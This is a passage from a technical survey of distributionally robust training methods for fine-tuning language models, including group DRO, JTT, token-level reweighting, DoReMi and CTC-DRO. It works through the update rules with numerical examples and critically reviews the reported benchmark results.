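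When losses are summed over tokens, KL weights favour longer answers much more strongly than standard fine-tuning does. If two answers have an average loss of 0.5 per token and are 100 and 110 tokens long, their summed losses are 50 and 55. In an ordinary average, the longer answer counts for 10% more than the shorter one, but with KL weights at $\tau = 1$ it counts for about 150 times as much. Anyone who applies these weights to SFT should therefore average the loss over each answer's tokens first.

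An example can also have a high loss because its answer is wrong. Tying the weights of many examples together, as Hu and colleagues recommend, at least prevents a single wrong answer from getting most of the weight.

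## Training for the worst-performing group of examples

Group DRO makes many examples share one weight. The developer divides the training data into groups in advance, for example by dialect, topic or type of label. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, so the objective is the worst-group loss,

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. This set permits large shifts of a limited kind. A group's share of the data can rise from under 1% to 100%, but the mix of examples inside the group stays the same.

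### The group DRO algorithm

An obvious approach is to find the worst group at each step and train only on that. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable under some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and changes it gradually. With minibatches, it works as follows:

1. Draw a batch and compute the average loss $L_g$ for each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
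3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Hold the weights fixed and take a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.3 and 1.5. With $\eta = 1$, the multipliers are 1.35 and 4.48, so the new weights are 0.23 and 0.77. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would move the weights to 0.08 and 0.92. With $\eta = 0.01$, the second group's weight would take 100 updates to reach 0.77, so one unusual batch would have little effect.

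The KL weights for single examples have the same exponential form, but the batch method computes them afresh for each batch. The group weights carry over from one step to the next, so they reflect the whole history of each group's losses. They settle only when all groups that still have weight have the same loss.

The extra arithmetic is trivial, and run time stayed within 5% of ordinary training. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error after $T$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. This bound on the error also grows slightly faster than the number of groups, so doubling the groups requires at least four times as many steps for the same guarantee. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

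### Networks that fit all their training data

A large network can reach almost zero loss on every training example, which nearly minimises both the average loss and the worst group's loss. The group weights then almost stop changing, because $\exp(\eta \cdot 0) = 1$, and the gradient almost vanishes whatever the weights are.

Fixed weights do not help either, as a linear model with more coefficients than training examples shows. If training starts from zero and uses squared loss, each gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the coefficients. Reweighting changes the combination added at each step, but if the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination fits every example exactly, so training ends at the same model for any positive weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) studies this problem for reweighting methods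 in general, including DRO.

Sagawa and colleagues measured the effect on bird photographs, celebrity faces and the sentence-pair task for BERT. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Data and training | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Faces, usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Sentence pairs, usual settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Birds, strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
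| Faces, strong penalty on large weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Sentence pairs, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under the usual settings, group DRO gained 17 points on the birds but made almost no difference on two of the datasets. The choice of objective mattered with regularisation, meaning any restriction that stops the network from fitting everything. On the birds, adding a strong penalty to standard training, which has no group weights, made the worst group much worse off. The network fitted the smallest groups poorly and classified only 35.7% of the worst group's *training* examples correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO with the same penalty.

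The stronger penalty did not help BERT, but stopping early did, and it lowered average accuracy by only 1.4 points. Fine-tuning often lasts just a few passes over the data anyway. Generative models are also less prone to the problem at first, because prompts with many acceptable answers keep the loss well above zero until the model starts to memorise. Several passes over a small dataset can still cause it. *Contextures* (2025) repeats the general advice that reweighting and DRO usually need either early stopping or much stronger regularisation than standard training.

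Even a regularised model can memorise a small group more easily than a large one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, the best value for the bird dataset, the loss of the smallest group, which has 56 examples, increases by 0.27, while that of a group of 2,500 would increase by 0.04. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on the bird dataset from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C = 4$ the adjustment was too large, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

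### Balancing the groups

A simpler approach is to give all groups equal weight from the start. The developer can discard examples until every group is as small as the smallest, or draw from the groups with equal probability, which repeats examples from small groups. Both methods can change the training mix drastically. In the sentence-pair data, discarding would leave 9,126 of the 206,175 examples. Equal sampling would show the model each example from the smallest group about 23 times as often as standard training does.

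Sagawa and colleagues compared equal sampling with group DRO, tuning the regularisation and stopping time for each method. Worst-group accuracy was as follows.

| Dataset | Standard training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Faces | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Balancing achieved most of the gain on images but failed on text, where the model focused on the rare group at the expense of others. However, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) later found that simple balancing could match more complicated methods.

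*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can reduce a support vector machine's error on its worst-performing group. A support vector machine is a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If the data has heavy tails, a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these can determine where the boundary goes. Discarding examples from the larger group until the groups are equal in size removes that advantage. The proof concerns linear classifiers, so it offers a possible mechanism but can't be used to predict what will happen in a language model.

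### When a fixed reweighting is enough

Balancing fixes the group weights before training, while group DRO adjusts them during training. The two are closely related. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, show that at any solution of the group DRO problem, some fixed set of group weights makes the gradient of the weighted loss zero. If no such weights existed, a small step in some direction would reduce every group's loss. That step would also reduce the largest loss, so the point could not have been a solution.

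A model with one parameter $\theta$ illustrates the weights. Its loss is $\theta^2$ on group A, which makes up 90% of the data, and $2(1-\theta)^2$ on group B.

| Training method | Weights on A and B | Best $\theta$ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.34 |
| Balanced | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Group DRO | 0.59 and 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

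A developer who knew the weights 0.59 and 0.41 could reach the group DRO solution by ordinary weighted training. Equal weights give A too little weight and make it the worst group. The right weights depend on both the group sizes and how the losses respond to training, so finding them is generally as hard as solving the DRO problem.

Group DRO is exactly equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the group losses only when those losses are convex. Without convexity, the group DRO solution can be a maximum of the weighted loss, and training would move away from it. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example in which group DRO has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising any weighted average gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou suspect that large networks often escape this problem because their loss surfaces are nearly flat in most directions, but they say a firm conclusion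 needs more evidence.

### Groups that are harder by nature

Comparing group losses makes sense only if the groups are about equally difficult. If one group consists of badly transcribed speech, its loss will stay high whatever the model learns. Group DRO would then accept large losses elsewhere for tiny improvements on that group. The remedy is to subtract a constant $r_g$ from each group's loss before taking the maximum:

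$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \big(L_g(\theta) - r_g\big).$$

A natural choice for $r_g$ is the lowest loss that the same type of model can reach when trained for that group alone. The objective then limits how much each group's loss increases from sharing a model with the others. This increase is an excess loss, with a separate reference model for each group. Estimating $r_g$ requires an additional training run per group, and a small group may have too little data for a good estimate.

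Choosing the constants also means judging which differences between groups are acceptable. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) gives a small example in which a linear classifier reached accuracies of 97% on the majority and 58% on the minority with standard training, and 83% and 82% with group DRO. The reported average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average counts both groups equally. Accuracy across the whole population would fall if the majority made up more than 63% of it.

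Słowik and Bottou recommend training a separate model for each group before using DRO. If the separate models are not good enough, a shared one will not be either, and the developer should collect more data or change the model. They also advise deploying the finished system experimentally and sampling the cases it handles least accurately, which may reveal a group that nobody had thought to define.

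### When group labels are missing

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. To label comments by the demographic groups they mention, for instance, annotators would have to check each comment for every identity. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's mistakes as a substitute. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train a standard model for a limited number of steps.
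2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a final model on data in which each of those examples appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

Training of the first model must stop early, or the model may fit every training example and leave no mistakes to collect. The model tends to learn the easy shortcut, such as treating a negation word as a sign of contradiction, so its mistakes are often examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. On four image and text datasets, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over standard training, closing 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. It lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

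JTT also did much better on the worst group than training on CVaR. Both methods emphasise badly predicted examples, but CVaR training reselects them at every step, while JTT fixes the list once and needs a second training run. Applying JTT to written answers would also require a new definition of a mistake, such as a loss above some threshold or a failed check of the final result. Training examples with wrong reference answers would end up on the list too.

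JTT still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues used a small labelled validation set to choose $\lambda$ and the length of the first run, and found these labels essential. A developer who has some labels can use them more directly. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses a few labelled examples to train a model to predict group membership, then runs group DRO on the predicted groups. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trains the network's features on one part of the data and retrains its final classification layer on another. This method has only one setting to tune and compared well with group DRO and JTT, including when only the validation data had group labels.

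With no labels at all, the groups have to come from the data. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, compared several ways of defining them while fine-tuning four models of the BERT type to fill in missing words. The sentences mentioned people of different genders, races and religions, and these three topics formed the predefined groups. The variants differ in which losses they use from each batch of 32 sentences:

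- TopK averages the six largest losses and ignores groups, which amounts to CVaR over roughly the worst fifth of the batch.
- TopK-Group averages the six largest losses within each predefined group and trains on the group with the highest result.
- TopK-AE does the same with six groups that a small additional network, an autoencoder, infers from the model's internal representation of each sentence.
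- RobustDebias also infers the groups, but gives more weight to sentences on rarer topics when training the autoencoder.

Gandhi and colleagues then measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped completion to an anti-stereotyped one. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 59.15% | 65.13% | 59.15% | 62.35% |
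| Group DRO | 59.75% | 58.61% | 58.76% | 60.59% |
| TopK | 65.91% | 57.62% | 57.59% | 57.86% |
| TopK-Group | 55.65% | 56.96% | 55.71% | 59.15% |
| TopK-AE | 53.32% | 55.18% | 54.65% | 56.63% |
| RobustDebias | 52.25% | 54.91% | 53.78% | 55.92% |

Inferred groups did better than predefined ones on all four models. TopK-AE, which needs no labels, achieved most of the improvement. RobustDebias added only 0.3 to 1.1 points and needs the topic of each sentence. Its advantage over TopK-AE grew to between 1 and 2 points when the researchers added many sentences about age, ability and body type, which made the three tested topics a minority. On the original three topics, all four models ranked meaningful completions above nonsensical ones at least as often after RobustDebias as after standard fine-tuning. With the added sentences, this rate fell by about 2 points for ALBERT and rose for the other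 three.

Why the method works is less clear. The predefined groups separate sentences about gender from sentences about religion, but a stereotype is a preference within one of these topics, such as "his" over "her" for a doctor, so equal losses across topics do not imply equal treatment within them. The number of training runs is also unclear, because the main text describes one run per method and the appendix describes averages over five. Differences of a point or less may therefore be noise.

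### Group DRO in generative fine-tuning

*STaR-DRO*, by Samah Fodeh and colleagues at Yale, is the most direct test on supervised fine-tuning of generative models. Their models annotate sentences from secure messages between patients and clinicians. For each sentence, the model writes a list of entries, each with one of nine communication codes, one of 38 sub-codes and the words that justify them. The nine codes are the groups. The two most common codes account for more than 65% of the labels, and the rarest has 26 labels.

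Standard group DRO has several problems here. Each processor handled three sentences at a time, so a batch usually lacked several of the codes, and the loss estimates for the others were noisy. The exponential update gives some weight to every group, even easy ones. Because the weights add up to 1, raising one lowers the rest. STaR-DRO changes the algorithm in three main ways.

The method first computes a smoothed estimate of each group's loss. For each group in the batch, the new estimate is $(1-\rho)$ times the old one plus $\rho$ times the current loss, with $\rho$ falling from 0.3 to 0.03 during training. A group absent from the batch keeps its old estimate. The method then divides the estimates by their average over the groups in the batch to get $a_g$, which measures only relative difficulty.

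It also replaces the exponential update with one that can set weights to exactly zero:

$$q_g^{\text{new}} = \max\!\big(q_g^{\alpha-1} + (\alpha-1)\,\eta\, a_g - \lambda,\; 0\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

The threshold $\lambda$ is the value that makes the new weights add up to 1. Suppose three groups have equal weights and relative losses of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8, and that $\eta = 0.8$. The exponential update gives weights of 0.18, 0.25 and 0.56. With $\alpha = 2$, the sparse update gives 0, 0.10 and 0.90. Fodeh and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 1.3, which make the sparse update closer to the exponential one.

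The last change converts these weights into multipliers for the training loss. A group whose weight is at or below the equal share gets a multiplier of 1, and a group above it gets a larger one, up to a ceiling between 10 and 30. With a ceiling of 15 and the researchers' default curve, the multipliers in the example are 1, 1 and 13.4.

The training loss divides by the sum of the multipliers, so a larger multiplier for a hard group reduces the relative weight of easy examples in the same batch. In a batch with one example from each of the three groups, the hard example would have 87% of the weight and the other two about 6.5% each. The ceiling ensures that an easy example always has at least a fixed fraction of a hard one's weight. Fodeh and colleagues describe this as emphasising hard groups without suppressing easy ones, which is only partly true.

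The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. The first number in each cell is for codes and the second is for sub-codes.

| Model | Standard fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 77.86 / 63.21 | 75.91 / 61.86 | 77.78 / 64.45 |
| Llama 3B | 78.85 / 64.90 | 76.74 / 63.55 | 79.98 / 66.03 |
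| Llama 8B | 78.61 / 66.52 | 76.94 / 64.31 | 79.77 / 66.80 |
| Llama 70B | 79.24 / 67.78 | 80.02 / 68.68 | 81.47 / 69.30 |

Standard group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller models by an average of 1.91 points for codes and 1.64 for sub-codes, and helped only the largest. STaR-DRO raised the sub-code score at every size and the code score at every size except 1B, where it fell by 0.08, although the paper states that both scores rose on all four models. Accuracy in picking out the supporting words also fell at every size, by at most 0.65 points.

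These gains are small for an experiment of this size. The training set has 1,268 sentences and the test set 1,933, all from one health system, and the results have no error bars. An accuracy near 80% on 1,933 items has a standard error of about 0.9 points, although comparing two models on the same items reduces the noise. The wording of the task instructions mattered more for small models. Using a more detailed prompt in standard fine-tuning raised the 1B model's code score by 11.3 points, but the 70B model's by only 0.3.

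The losses on validation data changed more than the F1 scores. Across the Llama models, STaR-DRO's group losses were on average 21.3% below those of standard fine-tuning and 14.8% below those of standard group DRO. The largest drop, from 0.496 to 0.247 on the 70B model, was for statements in which patients take an active part in their care. This group was difficult but not rare, as it was the second most common code. A lower loss did not guarantee better labels, since on the 3B model standard group DRO reduced the average group loss from 0.328 to 0.301 while its code score fell by 2.1 points. The F1 results pool all the codes, so they do not show how well the models labelled the worst one.

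Fodeh and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn on the 3B model. The full version gained 1.13 points on codes over standard fine-tuning. Without smoothing the gain was 0.07, and without the bounded multipliers the score fell by 0.55. They did not test the full version with only the update rule changed to the exponential one, so the benefit of sparse weights is unknown. Regularisation helped, as it had for Sagawa and colleagues. A tenfold increase in weight decay, which shrinks the trained weights towards zero, lowered the validation loss for all nine codes.

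The gain also depended on which tokens received the multipliers. Each answer can contain several entries, and the main version of STaR-DRO raises the weight of only the tokens in entries with a hard code. When the researchers applied the multipliers to whole answers instead, the 3B model's code score was 78.94, almost the same as the 78.85 from standard fine-tuning.

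## Applying group methods to tokens and to whole datasets

The group DRO objective works with anything that has an average loss, so we can choose what counts as a group. A group can consist of parts of examples, such as the rare words in every answer, or an entire dataset, such as all the mathematics problems in a training mix.

### Important and unimportant tokens

Kim, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *SFT-GO*, divide the tokens of each training example into important and unimportant ones. During standard fine-tuning, they found an average loss of 0.72 on words that carry content, such as "neurons", and 0.59 on function words such as "is". The two losses were similar at the start of training, and then a gap opened. Their objective combines the standard loss with a worst case over the two groups:

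$$L = (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{all}} + \lambda \max(L_{\text{important}},\, L_{\text{unimportant}})$$

Suppose 20% of tokens are important, the important group has the higher loss, and $\lambda = 0.9$. The important group then receives 92% of the total weight, and each important token counts 46 times as much as an unimportant one. If the unimportant group's loss becomes higher, each unimportant token instead counts about 12 times as much as an important one. Losses that discount unlikely tokens, by contrast, often reduce the weight of hard tokens.

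Kim and colleagues tried three ways of deciding which tokens are important:

- TF-IDF gives a high score to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the rest of the data. It needs no extra model, but every occurrence of a word in a text gets the same score.
- LLMLingua-2 is a small model built to shorten prompts. It estimates from context whether each token is worth keeping, but may do this badly in specialised fields or in languages with little data.
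- Excess loss is the model's loss on a token minus the loss of a reference model on the same token.

*Rho-1* (2024), a pretraining method, trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss, which is the model's loss minus a reference model's loss. *ssToken* (2025) explains that the loss on a token can stay low during training, stay high, rise or fall. The useful tokens are those with a high loss that training can reduce. A token that is unpredictable for both models has a low excess loss, so the method skips it. The drawback is that the developer first has to train the reference model on good data for the task.

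Kim and colleagues treat Rho-1 as a special case of their objective with $\lambda = 1$. The two match only while the tokens Rho-1 selects have the higher average loss, because otherwise the maximum picks the tokens Rho-1 would leave out.

The value of $\lambda$ can stay constant or fall during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the falling version is

$$\lambda = \max\big(\lambda_{\max}(1 - t/T),\; \lambda_{\min}\big).$$

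A schedule that falls from 0.9 to 0.01 concentrates training on the worse group early and ends close to standard fine-tuning. In a test with LLMLingua-2, the falling schedule was better for a 3B model (41.95 against 41.57), while a constant schedule was better for an 8B model (47.33 against 46.81). The main results match those of the better schedule for each model, so they slightly overstate the method's performance.

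### What the token results measure

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B on two instruction datasets, LIMA (1,030 carefully chosen examples) and Alpaca (51,760 synthetic ones). The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks over five training runs. The general knowledge benchmark MMLU counts twice because the models were tested on it both with and without worked examples in the prompt.

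| Method | LIMA, 3B | LIMA, 8B | Alpaca, 3B | Alpaca, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 40.55 | 45.12 | 43.96 | 50.02 |
| Excess loss (Rho-1) | 41.20 | 46.46 | 44.71 | 51.10 |
| TF-IDF | 41.89 | 46.95 | 44.52 | 51.14 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 41.95 | 47.33 | 44.89 | 51.21 |

LLMLingua-2 gained between 0.9 and 2.2 points, unevenly across benchmarks. On Alpaca, over three quarters of the 8B model's total gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Its score there rose from 43.96 to 51.35. On LIMA, the same model improved by 6.9 points at choosing sensible endings to short passages, but its MMLU and mathematics scores fell slightly.

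These benchmarks measure average quality. They differ from the training data, so they loosely test transfer, but Kim and colleagues did not report scores for weak groups of examples, several wordings of the same request or a controlled shift in the data. They prove that the best solution to their objective has a worst-group loss no higher than that of standard fine-tuning, but the groups in that proof are made up of tokens, and no user will send a request that calls for an answer containing only content words. The worst case in SFT-GO is therefore better understood as a rule for setting token weights than as protection against a shift that could happen.

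It is also unclear why the rule helps. With TF-IDF, the loss on important tokens soon fell below the loss on the others, and Kim and colleagues say that training then resembled standard training. Yet TF-IDF did nearly as well as LLMLingua-2, so the benefit may not depend on a lasting emphasis on important tokens.

### Token groups that target a shortcut

Group DRO over tokens has a clearer purpose when the groups correspond to a known fault. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?*, studied language models fine-tuned to recommend products. Every prompt contains the same task description and the titles of products in a user's history, and the model writes the title of the next product. The model can therefore learn which titles usually follow the task description and neglect the user's history.

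Wang and colleagues measured this by masking parts of the prompt and recording how much the output changed. Before fine-tuning, the task description and the history had about equal influence. Afterwards, the description had 4.7 times as much influence as the history for a dataset of toys and 6.6 times as much for one of clothing. They also sorted products into five equal groups by how probable their titles were without any history. Nearly 80% of top recommendations came from the most probable group, which contained only about 20% of the correct answers.

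Their method, GDRT, works as follows:

1. Replace the user's history with "N/A" and compute the log-probability of every token in the correct title.
2. Cluster the tokens into between two and ten groups according to these values.
3. Fine-tune with the full history and compute the average loss of each group.
4. Weight each group in proportion to $\exp(L_g/\tau)$, the formula for a KL ball.

Tokens that the model cannot predict from the boilerplate usually have a higher loss, so they get more weight. The model can reduce that loss only by using the history.

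The table compares GDRT with standard fine-tuning of Llama 3.2-3B. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the correct product was among the ten recommended. To measure imbalance, Wang and colleagues compared each product group's share of the top five recommendations with its share of users' histories, then took the gap between the largest and smallest difference.

| Dataset | Hit rate, standard | Hit rate, GDRT | Imbalance, standard | Imbalance, GDRT |
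|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 3.30% | 4.05% | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Clothing | 1.56% | 2.46% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Books | 2.28% | 2.44% | 0.47 | 0.22 |

GDRT beat the best competing method by an average of 24% on a measure that also rewards ranking the correct product higher. It took about as long to run as standard fine-tuning. Accuracy and balance improved together because the shortcut did not help the model tell users apart. The imbalance measure is partly circular, since it sorts products by nearly the same score that defines the training groups. The masking test is better evidence, and it also showed that the model relied less on the task description after GDRT.

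### Why datasets need a reference loss

When the groups are whole datasets, usually called domains, their losses can differ for reasons unrelated to how well the model has learned them. In Ma, Ma and colleagues (2024), *Task-level Distributionally Robust Optimization for Large Language Model-based Dense Retrieval*, one model had a loss of 3.93 on Yahoo questions and answers, 1.33 on English web searches and 0.69 on Chinese web searches. Group DRO would therefore put most of the training weight on Yahoo.

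The usual correction is excess loss, computed for a whole domain. Słowik and Bottou's version subtracts the loss of a separate model trained for each group, but one reference model for all domains is cheaper. Suppose that a training mix has three domains with these losses:

| Domain | Current loss | Reference loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 1.03 |
| Forum answers | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.15 |
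| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.50 |

The raw loss selects poetry, where little improvement is possible. The difference selects forum answers, and the ratio selects arithmetic because it measures improvement relative to the size of the loss. All three are reasonable definitions of the "worst" domain, but they lead to different training mixes.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) based *DoReMi*, a widely cited pretraining method, on excess loss. They first train a small reference model on the default mix of domains. They then train a second small model, the proxy, using group DRO on the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, with negative differences on individual tokens set to zero. They average the domain weights over the proxy's training run and use them as sampling proportions for a much larger model. DRO only sets the data mix for the larger model, which is trained in the standard way.

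Xie and colleagues used two models of 280 million parameters to choose the mix of training data for a model of 8 billion, drawing on a public collection of text from 22 sources. Choosing the mix took 8% of the compute needed to train the large model. Average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks rose by 6.5 points, and the large model reached the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The loss fell on all 22 domains, including scientific papers from one large archive, whose share had dropped from 10.5% to 0.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, which leaves room for text in between that also helps the other domains. The gains were smaller when they used the proxy's raw loss instead of the difference between the two small models' losses.

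The robustly trained proxy performed poorly at larger sizes. With 1 billion parameters, it did worse than an ordinarily trained model on all 22 domains, but a model of the same size trained on the domain proportions it produced beat the baseline on 19. Xie and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the proxy's training multiplies losses by weights instead of drawing more examples from the chosen domains.

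### Retrieval and speech

Ma and colleagues adapted this approach to fine-tuning. Their models turn questions and documents into lists of numbers so a search system can match them, and the loss is high when a wrong document matches better than the right one. Their method, tDRO, uses a model with 0.5 billion parameters to find weights for 25 datasets, then uses those weights to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion. They tested three measures of how badly the model was doing on a domain. The scores below are for the smallest model, on a set of English search tasks (BeIR), on searches within 18 languages (MIRACL) and on searches of English text with questions in 25 languages (MKQA).

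| Measure for weighting domains | BeIR | MIRACL | MKQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, equal sampling | 47.5 | 45.8 | 61.3 |
| Raw loss | 47.2 | 47.0 | 61.5 |
| Loss minus reference loss | 47.5 | 45.3 | 60.1 |
| Loss divided by reference loss | 48.3 | 49.1 | 62.2 |

Subtracting the reference loss worked in DoReMi but failed here. A loss 10% above the reference gives a difference of 0.39 on Yahoo but only 0.07 on Chinese web searches, so subtraction still favoured Yahoo heavily. Dividing by the reference loss removes this effect of scale, but a trivial difference can then produce a large ratio in a domain where the reference loss is near zero.

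Across six models, sampling by the new weights raised scores by an average of 2.4 points on MIRACL, 1.3 on MKQA and 0.4 on BeIR. Keeping only the 70% of datasets with the highest weights worked about as well. Much of the gain came from giving a larger share to multilingual data, including MIRACL's own training set, so part of the improvement came from more training on the tested task. The experiments also support Xie and colleagues' suspicion about sampling. When Ma and colleagues multiplied the losses by the same weights instead of changing the sampling, the MIRACL gain on the smallest model shrank from 3.3 points to 0.5.

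In speech recognition, a suitable reference is hard to find. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to transcribe several languages, using a loss that tends to grow with the length of a recording. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the models transcribed best. Dividing the loss by length did not solve the problem.

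Their method, CTC-DRO, makes two changes. It computes each language's loss on batches with about the same total duration of audio, and it replaces the group DRO update with

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\big(\eta L_g/(q_g+\alpha)\big)}{\sum_{h} q_h \exp\big(\eta L_h/(q_h+\alpha)\big)}.$$

Under the new rule, a group that already has a large weight gains weight more slowly. If two languages have constant losses of 2 and 1, group DRO eventually gives all the weight to the first. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new rule settles at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, because $q_g + \alpha$ becomes proportional to the loss. As $\alpha$ grows, the rule approaches group DRO, and at $\alpha = 1$ the first language in this example again gets all the weight.

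Bartelds and colleagues compared the methods in 14 settings, with two pretrained models and several sets of six languages. CTC-DRO had a lower error rate on the worst language than standard fine-tuning in all 14 settings, and a lower average error in 13. Its largest reduction in worst-language error was 47.1%, from 97.2 to 51.4 errors per 100 characters. The comparison somewhat favours both robust methods, because the researchers chose checkpoints for those methods by the worst language's error on development data and for the baseline by its loss. Even with this advantage, group DRO made the worst language worse in seven settings and the average worse in all of them. Of CTC-DRO's components, the smoothed update mattered most. In one ablation, removing it raised the worst-language error from 57.5 to 102.1, above the baseline's 90.0.

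### What a high loss can mean

*DomainPilot* (Zhang, 2026) gives a general reason to avoid weighting individual examples by their loss. A high loss can mean that an example contains something new and valuable, contains errors, covers a hard subject, or has too few tokens for a stable average. The loss alone cannot distinguish these cases. Averaging over thousands of tokens from one domain reduces the effect of odd examples and short texts, but it does not help when most of a domain is wrong or when one domain is harder than another.

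DomainPilot deals with difficulty by fitting a curve to each domain's loss during training, with no reference model:

$$L_i(D) = a_i D^{-\alpha_i} + b_i,$$

where $D$ is the number of training steps and $b_i$ the loss that remains however long training continues. Each domain's share then increases with three quantities: a high $b_i$, a low learning speed $\alpha_i$ and a large gap between the current loss and $b_i$. The gap is a form of excess loss. Rewarding a high $b_i$ works against it, because that is the part of the loss more data cannot remove.

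Zhang fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with the new proportions and the same total amount of data. Scores rose from 23.2 to 27.0 on programming problems, from 54.5 to 58.1 on tool use, and by about 2 points on general knowledge and competition mathematics. The larger gains in programming and tool use are plausible because those domains had received larger shares, but the reported fits do not explain them. For four of the five domains listed, $a_i$ is below $2 \times 10^{-11}$. With an $a_i$ this small, the curve is flat and its $\alpha_i$ does not measure learning speed. Zhang had also planned a second stage to account for effects between domains, but the results cover only the first.

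### Choosing the mix by average validation loss

A developer can also choose the proportions without optimising for the worst case. In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and Xing (2025) minimise the sum of the losses on validation data from each domain. They run small experiments that change the amount of data from one domain at a time, fit a curve for how each domain's loss depends on the amount of its own data and the amount from the other domains, and calculate the best mix for the full budget. With three domains, the resulting models had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) 0.66% above that of the best of 21 mixes tested by trial.

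This approach gives weak domains some protection. Each additional example from a domain helps less than the one before, so a domain with little data offers large gains and tends to receive a larger share. The sum still allows one domain to get worse if others improve enough. The approach also lets the developer use validation data that resembles the intended use, while DoReMi and tDRO use only losses on the training domains.

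Li and colleagues tested the method on Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, which they divided into six skills. The method raised the average score of Llama 3.1-70B from 61.1 to 63.8, but giving each skill the same number of tokens raised it to 63.6. For Qwen2.5-32B, giving each skill the same number of examples was slightly better than the calculated mix. Li and colleagues did not test a worst-case method, so their results do not show which objective is better for fine-tuning. For pretraining, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, report that most optimised mixes are only slightly better than equal sampling, or even worse. They also warn that proportions found with a small model may not suit a larger one.

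Both kinds of method use loss as a proxy for ability. With Li and colleagues' mix, the 70B model's perplexity on precise instruction following improved from 2.17 to 2.06, but its score on IFEval, a test of that skill, fell from 65.3 to 51.2. They suspect the model overfitted, because the mix repeated the small set of instruction-following examples many times. Under a worst-case objective using the same validation losses, this domain would have appeared to improve.

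## Training against worst-case changes in the input's internal representation

A fine-tuned model will receive requests that are not in its training data, including new wordings of familiar ones. Reweighting the training examples cannot cover these requests, because the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite for any distribution that gives probability to an input outside the training set. A Wasserstein ball can cover some of them because it includes distributions in which the training examples have been moved.

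### Moving the data at a cost

The training distribution puts probability $1/n$ on each of its $n$ examples. Turning it into another distribution means moving probability, and $c(z', z)$ is the cost per unit of moving it from $z$ to $z'$. The Wasserstein distance is the minimum total cost of doing this. With two examples and squared distance as the cost, moving one example by 0.2 has a total cost of $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.04 = 0.02$. Moving both by 0.14 has about the same total cost, so a ball of radius 0.02 around the training distribution contains both resulting distributions.

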